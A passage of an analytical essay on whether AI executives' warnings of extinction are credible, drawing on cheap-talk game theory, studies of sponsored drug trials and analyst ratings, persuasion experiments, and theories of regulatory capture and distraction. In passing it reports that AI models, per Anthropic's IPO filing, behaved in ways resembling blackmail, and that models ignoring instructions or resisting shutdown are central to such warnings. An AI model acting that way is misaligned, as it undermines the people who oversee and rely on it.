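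Amodei fits the role of the AI industry's Nixon less well than people often imply when they argue that his warnings must be true because he sells the product. His business does make him look like someone who would normally favour speed, but he was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, so he looks more like the left-winger who proposes a left-wing policy. Voters in the model would struggle to know what to conclude from him. Huang would be a much better Nixon, since he sells the chips and complains of alarmism. If he called for a halt to AI development, listeners would have good reason, under the model, to take notice.

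The leader in Cukierman and Tommasi's model also makes a binding proposal. If voters approve it, he has to live under a policy he would normally dislike, so Cukierman and Tommasi say the proposal is not cheap talk. A public warning about extinction doesn't commit the speaker to anything, and an executive who makes one can still approve a larger training run the same day.

### How bias blurs a message

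The standard model of non-binding messages comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), *Strategic Information Transmission*. A speaker knows something the listener doesn't, can send any message without penalty, and wants the listener to act a little differently from how a fully informed listener would choose to act. The paper proves that the speaker can then convey only which of several ranges the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof, but the theorem stands.

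Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, works through the simplest case, which economists call uniform-quadratic. For a technology warning, the true danger is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the speaker knows it. The listener chooses a level of precaution and wants it to equal the danger. The speaker wants it to exceed the danger by a fixed amount *b*, his bias. Each loses the square of the difference between the precaution chosen and the one they wanted.

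Exact reports can't work. If the listener believed them, a speaker with a bias of 0.1 who saw a danger of 0.4 would report 0.5. The listener would learn to subtract 0.1, the speaker would then add more, and so on. But the speaker may still be able to say "low" or "high" and have the listener believe him. Call the level of danger that divides the two words *c*. After "low", the listener's best guess is the middle of the lower range, *c*/2, and after "high" it is (1 + *c*)/2. A speaker who sees a danger of exactly *c* would like precaution of *c* + *b*. For him to have no preference between the two words, that figure must lie halfway between the two guesses:

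*c* + *b* = 1/4 + *c*/2, so *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the dividing line is at 0.3, so "high" covers everything from 0.3 to 1. With a bias of 0.25, meaning the speaker wants precautions only a quarter of the scale higher than the listener would choose, the line reaches zero. The speaker would then say "high" whatever he saw, and the listener would learn nothing. With a smaller bias, the speaker can use more words to distinguish more ranges. At 0.05, for example, he can distinguish three.

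The direction of the bias matters as well as its size. If the speaker wants too little precaution, by 0.1, the dividing line is at 0.7, so "high" means a danger between 0.7 and 1, and the listener's best guess on hearing it is 0.85. When the speaker wanted too much precaution by the same amount, the best guess was 0.65. Both listeners started at 0.5, so the warning raises the estimate by 0.35 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

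Several of the model's assumptions fail for AI. The model assumes that the speaker knows the true danger, whereas executives can only forecast it. It also assumes that the listener knows the size and direction of the speaker's bias, and that lying carries no penalty. But a chief executive who is about to sell shares may face lawsuits over what he tells investors, and that risk can make his words more informative. The 2023 statement does resemble one of the model's wide ranges, since people with very different estimates of the danger could all sign it.

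The model is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it reduces everything to one scale. Wolitzky gives an example, from work by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, of a seller with two products who only wants the buyer to buy something. The buyer has no reason to believe a claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller doesn't care which one the buyer takes. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an AI company that gains from alarm in general might be credible when it says which of two dangers worries it more, provided it gains equally from alarm about either. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, because a seller's slight preference for one product could spoil them.

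### When nobody is sure of the motive

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows the speaker's bias exactly, but the public is still arguing about the bias of AI executives. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, model this kind of uncertainty. Their investors can't tell whether a stock analyst shares their interests or has other aims, such as pushing up the price of a share that his employer wants to sell.

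Morgan and Stocken find that if investors have any doubt about an analyst's motives, he cannot pass on everything he knows. He can only sort shares into a few broad categories, much like the buy, hold and sell ratings that real brokerages use. Under certain conditions an honest analyst can convince investors of bad news about a share, but never of good news, because an analyst who wanted to push the price up would also have said "buy" but would be unlikely to have given the share a bad rating.

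The honest analyst loses credibility because dishonest analysts exist, and the executive in the worked example has the same problem. If the warning really does hurt him, a listener who knows that would raise their belief to 53%, but a listener who can't rule out a profit motive would raise it only to 19%. He can't close the gap by insisting that he is honest, because a dishonest executive would insist too.

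Everyone agrees that a dishonest stock analyst would prefer to give a "buy" rating, but people disagree about what a dishonest AI company would prefer to say. If dishonest companies play down the dangers, a warning of extinction is like a "sell" rating and deserves belief. If they use danger to advertise the power of their products, the warning is like a "buy" rating, and the credible announcement would be that the technology is weaker than people think. A listener has to work out what companies gain from alarm before Morgan and Stocken's result is useful. Investors can also learn which analysts to trust by comparing their ratings with how shares perform over the following year, but nobody can build up that kind of record on human extinction.

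### One message to two audiences

A public warning about AI reaches both investors and regulators at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show that adding a second audience can raise or lower a speaker's credibility. In their model, the speaker knows which of two states is true (here, that the technology is dangerous or that it is safe), and a statement helps or hurts the speaker only through how each audience reacts to it.

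Imagine an executive who always wants investors to think the technology dangerous, because they take danger as a sign of power. He always wants regulators to think it safe, because he dislikes regulation. Neither audience has reason to believe him in private. But suppose that telling the truth, instead of the opposite, would bring him these gains and losses:

| True state | From investors | From regulators | Total in public |
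|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| Safe | −3 | +5 | +2 |

In public, the speaker does better by telling the truth in both states, so both audiences can believe him. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants to look rich to bond-raters and poor to a union.

Opposing audiences keep an executive honest only if raising the alarm benefits him when the technology is dangerous and hurts him when it is safe. Defenders of the AI companies sometimes overlook this when they argue that the warnings must be honest because they annoy some audience. Suppose that alarm gains the executive 5 with investors and loses him 3 with regulators, whether or not the technology is dangerous. He comes out 2 ahead either way, so nobody should believe him. The balance could depend on the truth if needless regulation of a safe product would hurt him more than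 regulation of a dangerous one. But if he would like the regulation because it keeps out competitors, he gains with both audiences whether or not the technology is dangerous, and his warning is no evidence of risk.

A second audience can also make a speaker less honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Suppose an executive would gain 2 from telling regulators the truth in private, whether or not the technology is dangerous. If investors were also listening, he would lose 5 by admitting danger, so in public he would deny it. Farrell and Gibbons mention letters of recommendation, whose writers may be less honest if they know the subject will read them. A confidential briefing to a regulator can therefore be better evidence than a speech. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a similar difference between audiences, although both statements were public. Altman wrote of the threat to humanity's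 existence in 2015, but did not mention it when he addressed Congress in 2023, and instead listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity.

Sometimes a speaker does best by revealing nothing. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each will stay as long as she thinks she has a fair chance of getting it, so the boss keeps both by refusing to say who is ahead. A vague warning can likewise satisfy two audiences if investors take it as a sign that the technology is powerful and regulators take it as a sign that the company is acting responsibly. An executive in that position has little reason to give a probability.

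Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation, although chief executives make public statements every month and people compare them. They also assume that nobody can verify the message. *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that if the speaker can have his statements certified, mutual discipline disappears, and he may in some cases reveal everything to each audience in private but not in public. Outsiders can certify some of what AI companies say, such as accounts of past incidents, but not a forecast of extinction. One speech may contain both kinds of claim, so neither model covers all of it.

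### Examining the machine instead of the speaker

If Anyone Builds It replies that executives' motives have no bearing on how machines would behave. This is most useful as advice to examine the evidence behind a warning. Suppose that an executive's warning rests entirely on a set of test results, and that a listener reads the same results and understands them as well as he does. The results raise the listener's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 40%. Hearing the warning should not change that estimate further, because given those results, the executive was just as likely to warn whether or not the danger is real. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 whatever his motives, and a listener who updated again would be counting the results twice.

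The warning is still some evidence of risk if the executive has seen results that the listener hasn't, or if he is better at interpreting them. An outsider who has read every published paper on AI may still learn something from an insider's warning.

A lay reader can use the reply for claims about events if the evidence is public and they, or someone they know who has no stake, can follow it. The attack on Hugging Face qualifies because METR investigated it.

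The claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone is much harder to check, because for now there is only an argument to examine. A patient reader can check whether the argument's steps follow from one another and whether critics have found a gap, whoever wrote it. But whether the premises are true depends on how future systems will develop, and Hubinger and Ng disagree about that although both know far more than most readers. Someone who sides with whichever of them seems the better expert is relying on testimony again, and so has to consider motives. Even *If Anyone Builds It* asks readers to set aside the schemes of executives but then appeals to the testimony of a Nobel laureate, whistleblowers and hundreds of worried researchers.

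Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model unless the company gives them access. Until it does, the company's word is most of the evidence the public has, and the public has to guess how often the company would warn when there was no danger.

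## How investors, voters and readers weigh a speaker's interest

Researchers in finance, politics and psychology have measured how people respond to speakers with something at stake. Most of their studies are about persuasion, and most find that people believe a speaker more when he goes against his own interest. It is harder to study whether such a speaker is also right more often, because researchers have to check his claim against what later happened. The evidence on accuracy comes from the stock market, where share prices roughly show within a year whether he was right.

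### How often sponsors get good news

A warning from people who profit from a technology is surprising only if such people usually report good news. Medical researchers can check whether this happens in their field, because most reports of clinical trials name their funders. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review of industry sponsorship for Cochrane, an organisation that collects and assesses medical evidence. They drew on 75 earlier studies, which according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* compared more than 8,000 trials. Company-sponsored trials were 27% more likely than other trials to find that the treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

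Even a seemingly modest bias in sponsored trials can make unfavourable conclusions much rarer. If independent trials reached a favourable conclusion 60% of the time and sponsored trials did so about 80% of the time, unfavourable conclusions would be about half as common in sponsored trials, at 20% rather than 40%.

Part of the difference in results between sponsored and other drug trials may be innocent, since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored trials did no worse on the usual checks of method, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the drug. But those checks don't show whether a company tested its drug against a weak competitor or left a disappointing trial unpublished.

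There is less evidence about harms, which is a limitation here because a warning is a report of harm. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes an earlier edition of the Cochrane review, which found that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms. In the 2017 update, only four papers had usable figures on this, and the estimate was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

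In some areas of medicine, sponsored studies never report bad news for the sponsor. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed studies of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, are worth their price. Every company-sponsored study favoured the sponsor's statin, even against rival statins. If two makers each find that their own drug is better value than the other's, at least one of them is wrong. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 heavily cited trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Doctors tend to cite successes, so these percentages are probably higher than in sponsored trials generally.

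### Analysts who say "sell"

Stock analysts have several reasons to prefer a "buy" rating. Any client can act on it, while a "sell" rating is mostly useful to clients who already own the share. A company may stop talking to an analyst who criticises it. If the analyst works for an investment bank, the bank may also want the company's business. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) quotes a Morgan Stanley memo, reported by the Wall Street Journal in 1992, whose stated aim was a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

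Brokerages issue far more "buy" ratings than "sell" ratings, as one would expect. *Can Investors Profit from the Prophets?* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2001) covers about 360,000 ratings that 269 American brokerages issued between 1985 and 1996. According to a CFA Institute (2001) summary of the paper, 54% were "buy" or "strong buy" and only 7% were "sell" or "strong sell".

*Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?* (Womack, 1996) examined share prices after 1,573 rating changes by analysts at 14 large brokerages between 1989 and 1991. Prices moved sharply at the announcement and kept moving afterwards. They rose a further 2.4% on average within about a month of a new "buy" rating, and fell a further 9.1% over the six months after a new "sell".

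This later movement is evidence that the analysts were right on average and that investors had not believed them enough, especially when they said "sell". But it doesn't prove that "sell" was more reliable *because* it went against the analyst's interest. Prices may take longer to reflect bad news, since managers are slow to admit it and investors who don't own a share can't easily bet against it.

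The larger study by Barber and colleagues had similar results. They sorted shares by analysts' average rating. After adjusting for risk and other known influences on returns, the best-rated group returned about 4% a year more than expected and the worst-rated group about 5% less. An investor who reacted a week late could no longer count on a gain from the best-rated shares, but the worst-rated ones still fell short by more than 4%. After trading costs, neither buying the best-rated shares nor betting against the worst-rated ones reliably made money. Among the few hundred largest companies, returns did not differ reliably by rating, perhaps because so many other people were already studying those companies.

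### Banks that knew more and advised worse

The study by Michaely and Womack is closer to the AI case, because it concerns speakers who have both special knowledge and a financial interest. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter examines its books, sets the price and finds buyers. The underwriter's analyst then often recommends the shares. He could be the best person to listen to, because his bank has seen more than anyone else outside the company, or the worst, because his bank has just sold the shares and hopes for more of the company's business.

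Michaely and Womack found 214 "buy" recommendations on 391 companies that had gone public in 1990 and 1991, 112 from underwriters and 102 from other firms. They compared each share's return with the average for companies of similar size.

| Average return relative to similar-sized companies | "Buy" from the underwriter | "Buy" from another firm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
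| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Twelve months after it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The underwriters tended to say "buy" after the price had slipped, as a bank would if it wanted to prop the price up. Investors seem to have trusted them a little less than other firms, though the difference in the three-day figures could be chance. Any discount investors applied to the underwriters' advice was much too small, because a year later the gap had grown to 18 percentage points. Only 41% of the shares that underwriters recommended beat similar companies over that year.

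To check whether some banks were just worse at judging companies, Michaely and Womack compared each of 14 banks' recommendations of companies it had underwritten with its recommendations of companies it had not. Twelve of the banks did better when they recommended companies they had not underwritten. What the underwriters had learned from the companies' books didn't make up for their bias.

The analysts may still have meant what they wrote. Michaely and Womack point out that a company may choose the bank that values it most highly, and that analysts can grow attached to companies they helped bring to market. In either case the analyst's advice would be sincere but bad. The study provides little evidence about underwriters who warned, because only three of the 360 recommendations were "sell", and all three came from firms that had not underwritten the stock.

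Other researchers think investors adjust for analysts' conflicts better than this. Lin and McNichols found that prices fell more after a "hold" from a lead underwriter than after one from an unaffiliated analyst. They concluded that investors expected the underwriter's analyst to write "hold" when he thought "sell". After the first few days, they found no significant difference between the returns on the two groups' recommendations. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter?*, measured how much each brokerage depended on investment banking and found that larger conflicts went with more optimistic ratings. But price movements suggested that investors allowed for this, and shares did no worse over the next year when the analyst had a larger conflict.

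### Are statements against interest more accurate?

*Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) is the most direct test, because it compares banks with firms that have no banking business and looks at good and bad ratings separately. From January 1996 to June 2003, shares that independent firms rated "buy" did better than the banks' choices by almost 8 percentage points a year. The banks' "hold" and "sell" ratings were the more useful ones. Shares they rated this way went on to do worse than shares that independent firms rated the same way, by 4.5 points a year according to the University of Michigan's *Buying stocks?* and by 4 points according to UC Davis' *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says*. The banks' advice was therefore worse than the independent firms' only on "buy" ratings,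 which were the ones that suited the banks.

This is what one would expect if a bank's analyst, like the enthusiastic adviser in Letterie and Swank's model, says no only when things are very bad. It is hard to explain by banks hiring better analysts, because better analysts should also have picked better shares to buy.

Much of the study's 8-point gap comes from a single crash, because the banks' bad "buy" advice was concentrated in the period after the NASDAQ index of technology shares peaked in 2000. The figure for bad ratings also combines "sell" with "hold", which is a mild warning. LeCompte's *The (Dynamic) Meanings of Buy, Hold and Sell* summarises another study that separates the two, using about 24,000 recommendations from 1994 to 2005. Shares that lead underwriters rated "sell" underperformed both the market and independent brokers' recommendations by a risk-adjusted 0.70% a month,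 or roughly 8% a year.

These results support the idea that a warning against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than an ordinary one, but the advantage is several percentage points a year, nothing like the jump from 10% to 53% in the worked example. The results also come from a business in which everyone knew which rating the banks preferred to give, while people don't agree on what AI companies would prefer to say.

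### Endorsements that surprise readers

Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied whether readers take newspaper editors' known political leanings into account when those editors endorse a presidential candidate. They used daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 campaigns that asked Americans how they would vote and which newspaper they read, so they could compare how readers planned to vote before and after their paper's endorsement.

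In their 2008 working paper, Knight and Chiang first estimated how likely each newspaper was to endorse the Democrat, given who owned it and how its readers already intended to vote. For 2000, the estimate was 90% for the New York Times, 54% for the Washington Post and 17% for the Dallas Morning News. Their model then gives less likely endorsements more weight. By their formula, an endorsement of Al Gore from the Dallas Morning News would have been more than seven times as persuasive as the one the New York Times gave him.

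Knight and Chiang estimate that the Dallas paper, which endorsed George W. Bush as expected, and the New York Times each won over less than 1% of their readers, while two newspapers that surprised their readers, the Chicago Sun-Times by endorsing Bush and the Denver Post by endorsing Gore, each won over about 3%. Brown University reported similar estimates in 2011, when the study was published. When Knight and Chiang treated all endorsements alike, whether or not they were surprising, they found no clear effect.

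Knight and Chiang tested whether surprising endorsements only seem more persuasive because of who reads them. Most New York Times readers, for example, already supported Gore, so he had few of them left to win. When they repeated the analysis with only readers who called themselves moderates, the effect grew stronger. But it was only marginally significant when they allowed for separate trends in opinion among each paper's readers, and when they estimated the two elections separately, it was clear only in 2004.

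If readers discount in this way, a biased newspaper gains nothing on average from its bias. Each endorsement of its usual party persuades a few readers, a rare endorsement of the other party persuades many more, and in the model the two effects cancel. The study shows that voters treat a surprising endorsement as a sign of a candidate's quality, but it didn't measure whether those candidates make better presidents, so the voters could be mistaken.

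### Criminals, reluctant witnesses and Republicans

In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams attributed the same arguments to different speakers. People read a newspaper-style interview with either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal called Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano. When the criminal argued for weaker prosecutors, he persuaded hardly anyone. When he argued for stronger ones, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor. Readers treated an argument against his own interest as a sign of sincerity, but the researchers had written the interviews, so the argument was no more likely to be true when it was attributed to him.

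In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken proposed that an audience can suspect a speaker of two kinds of bias. A speaker with a *knowledge bias* has a one-sided view of the facts because of his background, while one with a *reporting bias* knows better but tells his listeners what they want to hear. Their participants read a message in favour of protecting the environment, which persuaded them more when the speaker's background or his audience had led them to expect a message in favour of business.

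Someone who worries that Amodei says alarming things about AI for commercial reasons suspects a reporting bias. Evidence that he held the same view in 2013 helps remove that suspicion, but a skeptic may still suspect that he learned to see AI as a danger by spending his career among people who see it that way.

In 1967, William Arnold and James McCroskey studied reluctant testimony, meaning testimony that hurts the witness's own side. Audiences found a reluctant witness more credible than one who served his own interest, but no more credible than a witness with no stake. In Calvert's theory, a biased adviser's unexpected warning can be worth more than a neutral adviser's, but these audiences gave reluctant witnesses no such advantage. If they are typical, a chief executive whose warning goes against his own interest will seem no more credible than a disinterested scientist.

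Political scientists have used the effect to correct falsehoods. Adam Berinsky (2015) ran experiments on ways to rebut the rumour that the 2010 American health reform law would set up "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. Republicans had the most to gain from the rumour, and a rebuttal from a Republican politician did more to make people reject it than one from a Democrat or a neutral source. It worked on Democrats as well as Republicans. Berinsky also warned that rebutting a rumour means repeating it, which makes it more familiar and so easier to believe.

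In a similar experiment on climate change, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) showed people statements about the scientific consensus and varied who made them. Republicans, whose party has often disputed the science, were the most effective messengers.

Party loyalty complicates both results. A Republican listener may believe a Republican politician because they are on the same side, whether or not the politician is speaking against his interest. Berinsky's result for Democrats is the better evidence, because they had no such reason to trust a Republican. Both experiments also used statements the researchers already knew to be true, and a speaker who breaks with his party over a false claim might be just as persuasive.

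### When everyone knows about the conflict

In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which declaring an interest did harm. People often suggest that speakers make such declarations and let listeners make up their own minds. Participants in the experiment had to guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely sent them a suggested figure.

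Advisers who were paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate.

Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the guessers to discount their advice, as speakers do in Crawford and Sobel's model. Or they may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. The guessers also had trouble because it is hard to ignore a number after hearing it, even for a listener who distrusts its source.

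Amodei's stake in Anthropic is well known, so his audience is like the guessers who knew about the conflict of interest. Someone who hears him put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25% may subtract a few points for self-interest and feel sceptical enough, but still end up much closer to 25% than if he had given no figure. The same would happen if Nvidia's chief executive gave a reassuring 1% and the listener added a little.

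### Whether the public believes AI executives

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, nearly six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did more than half of the AI experts in a parallel survey. But the question was about how the companies will behave, so the answers don't show whether people believe the companies' warnings. Someone who thinks the companies are reckless might still believe those warnings, or might think the companies would say anything to raise their share prices.

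Share prices are weak evidence of whether investors believe a warning about AI. When technology shares fell in September 2026 after Amodei called for a slowdown, investors evidently thought his words could cost the industry money. The prospect of new rules or slower releases would have been enough to worry them, even if they didn't believe that AI endangers anyone's life.

A better test would copy Walster's design. Researchers would show randomly chosen people the same extinction warning, attributed to the head of an AI company, a university scientist or an employee who has just resigned, and then ask how dangerous AI is. They would also need to ask what each person thinks the speaker gains by warning. Walster didn't need to ask this, because everyone knows what a criminal wants from prosecutors. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find. The older studies suggest that a chief executive's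 warning would be more persuasive to people who think alarm costs the company money than to people who think it sells the company's products.

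## Ways a warning can pay the person who gives it

Critics of the AI companies have suggested several ways an executive could profit from warning about AI. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists publicity, favourable regulation, recruitment and investment among them. A company can gain all of these even if the danger is real. A profit motive weakens a warning as evidence only to the extent that it makes people more likely to give one when there is no danger.

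### Advertising the product's power

Serazio makes the advertising argument as a joke, saying that if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails. An investor who hears that a product could end the world infers that it must be extraordinarily capable and pays more for a share of it. Serazio thinks AI companies need this kind of faith more than most businesses do, because their technology is so expensive and their business model is still speculative. As early as June 2015, Altman predicted that AI would probably destroy the world but that people would build great companies first. According to Astral Codex Ten, not everyone thinks he was serious.

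A company can also sell protection from the danger it describes. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) reports that Altman warned energy utilities about an AI attack on the power grid while pitching them OpenAI products. A utility that believed him had a reason to buy them. Still, attacks on power grids are a more familiar danger than extinction, and a utility's own engineers can judge how exposed its grid is.

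The advertising argument explains warnings about some dangers much better than others. A customer who hears that an AI system could help design a virus learns that it is good at biology. If he hears that it may ignore instructions or resist being shut down, he learns that it is unreliable, which makes it a worse product. A company that warned in order to advertise would therefore talk about its systems' power and say little about disobedience. But disobedience is central to the extinction warnings, and Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail.

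Serazio's own research also seems to count against his argument. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes advertise help with organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, the companies would probably use it in their paid advertising. He could answer that the commercials are for consumers and the extinction talk is for investors.

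Anthropic's pitch to investors gives only limited support to the idea that executives warn of danger to raise the share price. The founders wrote in a letter to prospective shareholders that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which presents danger as a sign of power. But the blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic was trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Executives who thought danger raised the share price would have had reason to emphasize it there.

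It is also hard to show that the warnings bring in money. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction became common. They find no evidence that the talk caused the growth, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success caused both.

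Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 presents the same problem. The company raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Its warnings didn't scare investors away, but investors could also see that its revenue had grown 45% in three months, which is enough to explain their interest. Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried about extinction, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten, so founders can raise large sums without warning about extinction.

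### Rules that burden rivals

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance he called *bootleggers and Baptists*. Some American towns banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument, so a politician could vote for the ban and please both groups without mentioning the bootleggers.

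The Baptists in Yandle's story mean what they say, and they don't need to meet the bootleggers. The bootleggers' profits have no bearing on whether Sunday drinking does harm. In 2023, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cast people who sincerely fear the technology as Baptists and chief executives who want protection from competitors as bootleggers, though Amodei could be both.

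A regulation that raises a company's costs can still benefit it by hurting its rivals more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy *raising rivals' costs* in 1983. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a new safety audit costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in sales spends 0.1% of its revenue on the audit. A start-up with $40 million in sales would have to spend half of its revenue, so it closes. If the large company takes over all the start-up's sales and keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it earns another $24 million, which is $4 million more than it spends on the audit.

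Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, gained in a similar way from a 2009 American law that gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to regulate cigarettes. The company sold about half of the country's cigarettes and had supported such regulation for years, as had health groups such as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Its main competitors opposed the bill, and critics nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. The law restricted advertising, which a small brand needs more than the market leader does. It also made companies submit new products for federal review, but let cigarettes already on the market in early 2007 stay on sale. Several competitors sued over the marketing restrictions, but Philip Morris did not join them.

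In 2005, Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied Philip Morris's internal documents and found that the company hoped regulation would make it look responsible and help it in lawsuits. Someone who noticed in 2009 that Philip Morris stood to gain and concluded that the dangers of smoking were exaggerated would have been seriously mistaken. Smoking was as deadly as the health groups said. The company's motive was, however, a good reason to be suspicious of its advice about the details of tobacco regulation.

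AI companies might like to burden their rivals. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models, which customers can run on their own computers, are only a little over four months behind the best closed American ones. Max von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute, told the magazine he thinks many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but added that the companies "don't have huge moats", meaning lasting protection from competitors. Goble (2026) reports in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* that Michael Burry, who had already accused the large companies of trying to stifle smaller ones, called the warnings "hype and puffery".

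Whether a safety rule would hurt these cheaper rivals depends on how its threshold is set. If the rule covers every model above a fixed level of capability, the leaders have to comply first and the rivals about four months later, though the rivals may find the cost harder to bear. If the threshold rises as the best models improve, the rivals may never have to comply. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would ask for a fixed threshold, while one that wanted only to control the most dangerous systems might accept either.

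Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan commentary, attacks the legislative principles that Amodei published on 30 November. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organisations that they license. Hot Air objects that people with personal or financial ties to Anthropic run much of the AI safety field, so the company's friends would inspect its competitors. This is a reasonable worry, since few organisations can test the most advanced models. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society* also argues that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture. But under the plan as Hot Air describes it, the government would decide which testers to license and could also block Anthropic's own training and releases.

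One reason to doubt the capture theory is that so few large companies have acted on it. If safety rules mainly protected incumbents, Meta should want them. Yet much of the industry's lobbying has been against rules, as Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* points out. Goble calls requests for regulation an old tactic of big business, but her main historical examples, including the railroad law of 1887 and the break-up of AT&T, show the government restraining powerful companies. The Philip Morris case supports her claim better, though the company's competitors fought the bill.

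### Diverting attention from present harms

In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful, and decided to ask for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, says other industries copied them, and that even the nuclear industry always played down the chance of a catastrophe. He thinks AI companies have found a different way to avoid regulation, which is to talk about much larger harm that might come later instead of disputing the harm their products do now.

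If the strategy works, companies gain because politicians spend less time on discrimination, deepfakes and other documented problems. Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. European and American policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the language of the *Statement on AI Risk*, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says that some months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

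This sequence fits his theory, but it also fits a simpler one, in which ChatGPT impressed politicians and they became keener to attract AI companies. His comparison with Elon Musk's hyperloop is weaker. He says Musk promoted that imaginary transport system in 2013 to stop a high-speed railway in California, and that the trick worked, but California began building the railway in 2015.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, made a similar complaint in 2023. She argued that talk of a future catastrophe drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming, who often had little power. Sarah Shoker, who used to work at OpenAI, has said much the same.

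Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in a 2025 paper. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or praised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. So public concern about one risk doesn't seem to displace concern about the other. But Kayser-Bril's argument is about politicians, and people's responses to a few headlines can't show how a legislature will divide its limited time.

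Swoboda and colleagues come closer to answering him. They reconstruct the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence, and leads both companies and legislators to focus on future risks. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. They find little support for either premise. In 2024, for example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. If talk of extinction had distracted him from present harms, one would expect the reverse.

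They also doubt that talking about extinction would be a safe way to avoid regulation, because it would probably worry the public and lead to more rules. They accept that there are some trade-offs. Work to remove bias from training data, for example, may do little to prevent a catastrophe. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, so readers who discount company executives for their interests should discount this paper a little too. Anyone can check the public record of the bills and the veto, though.

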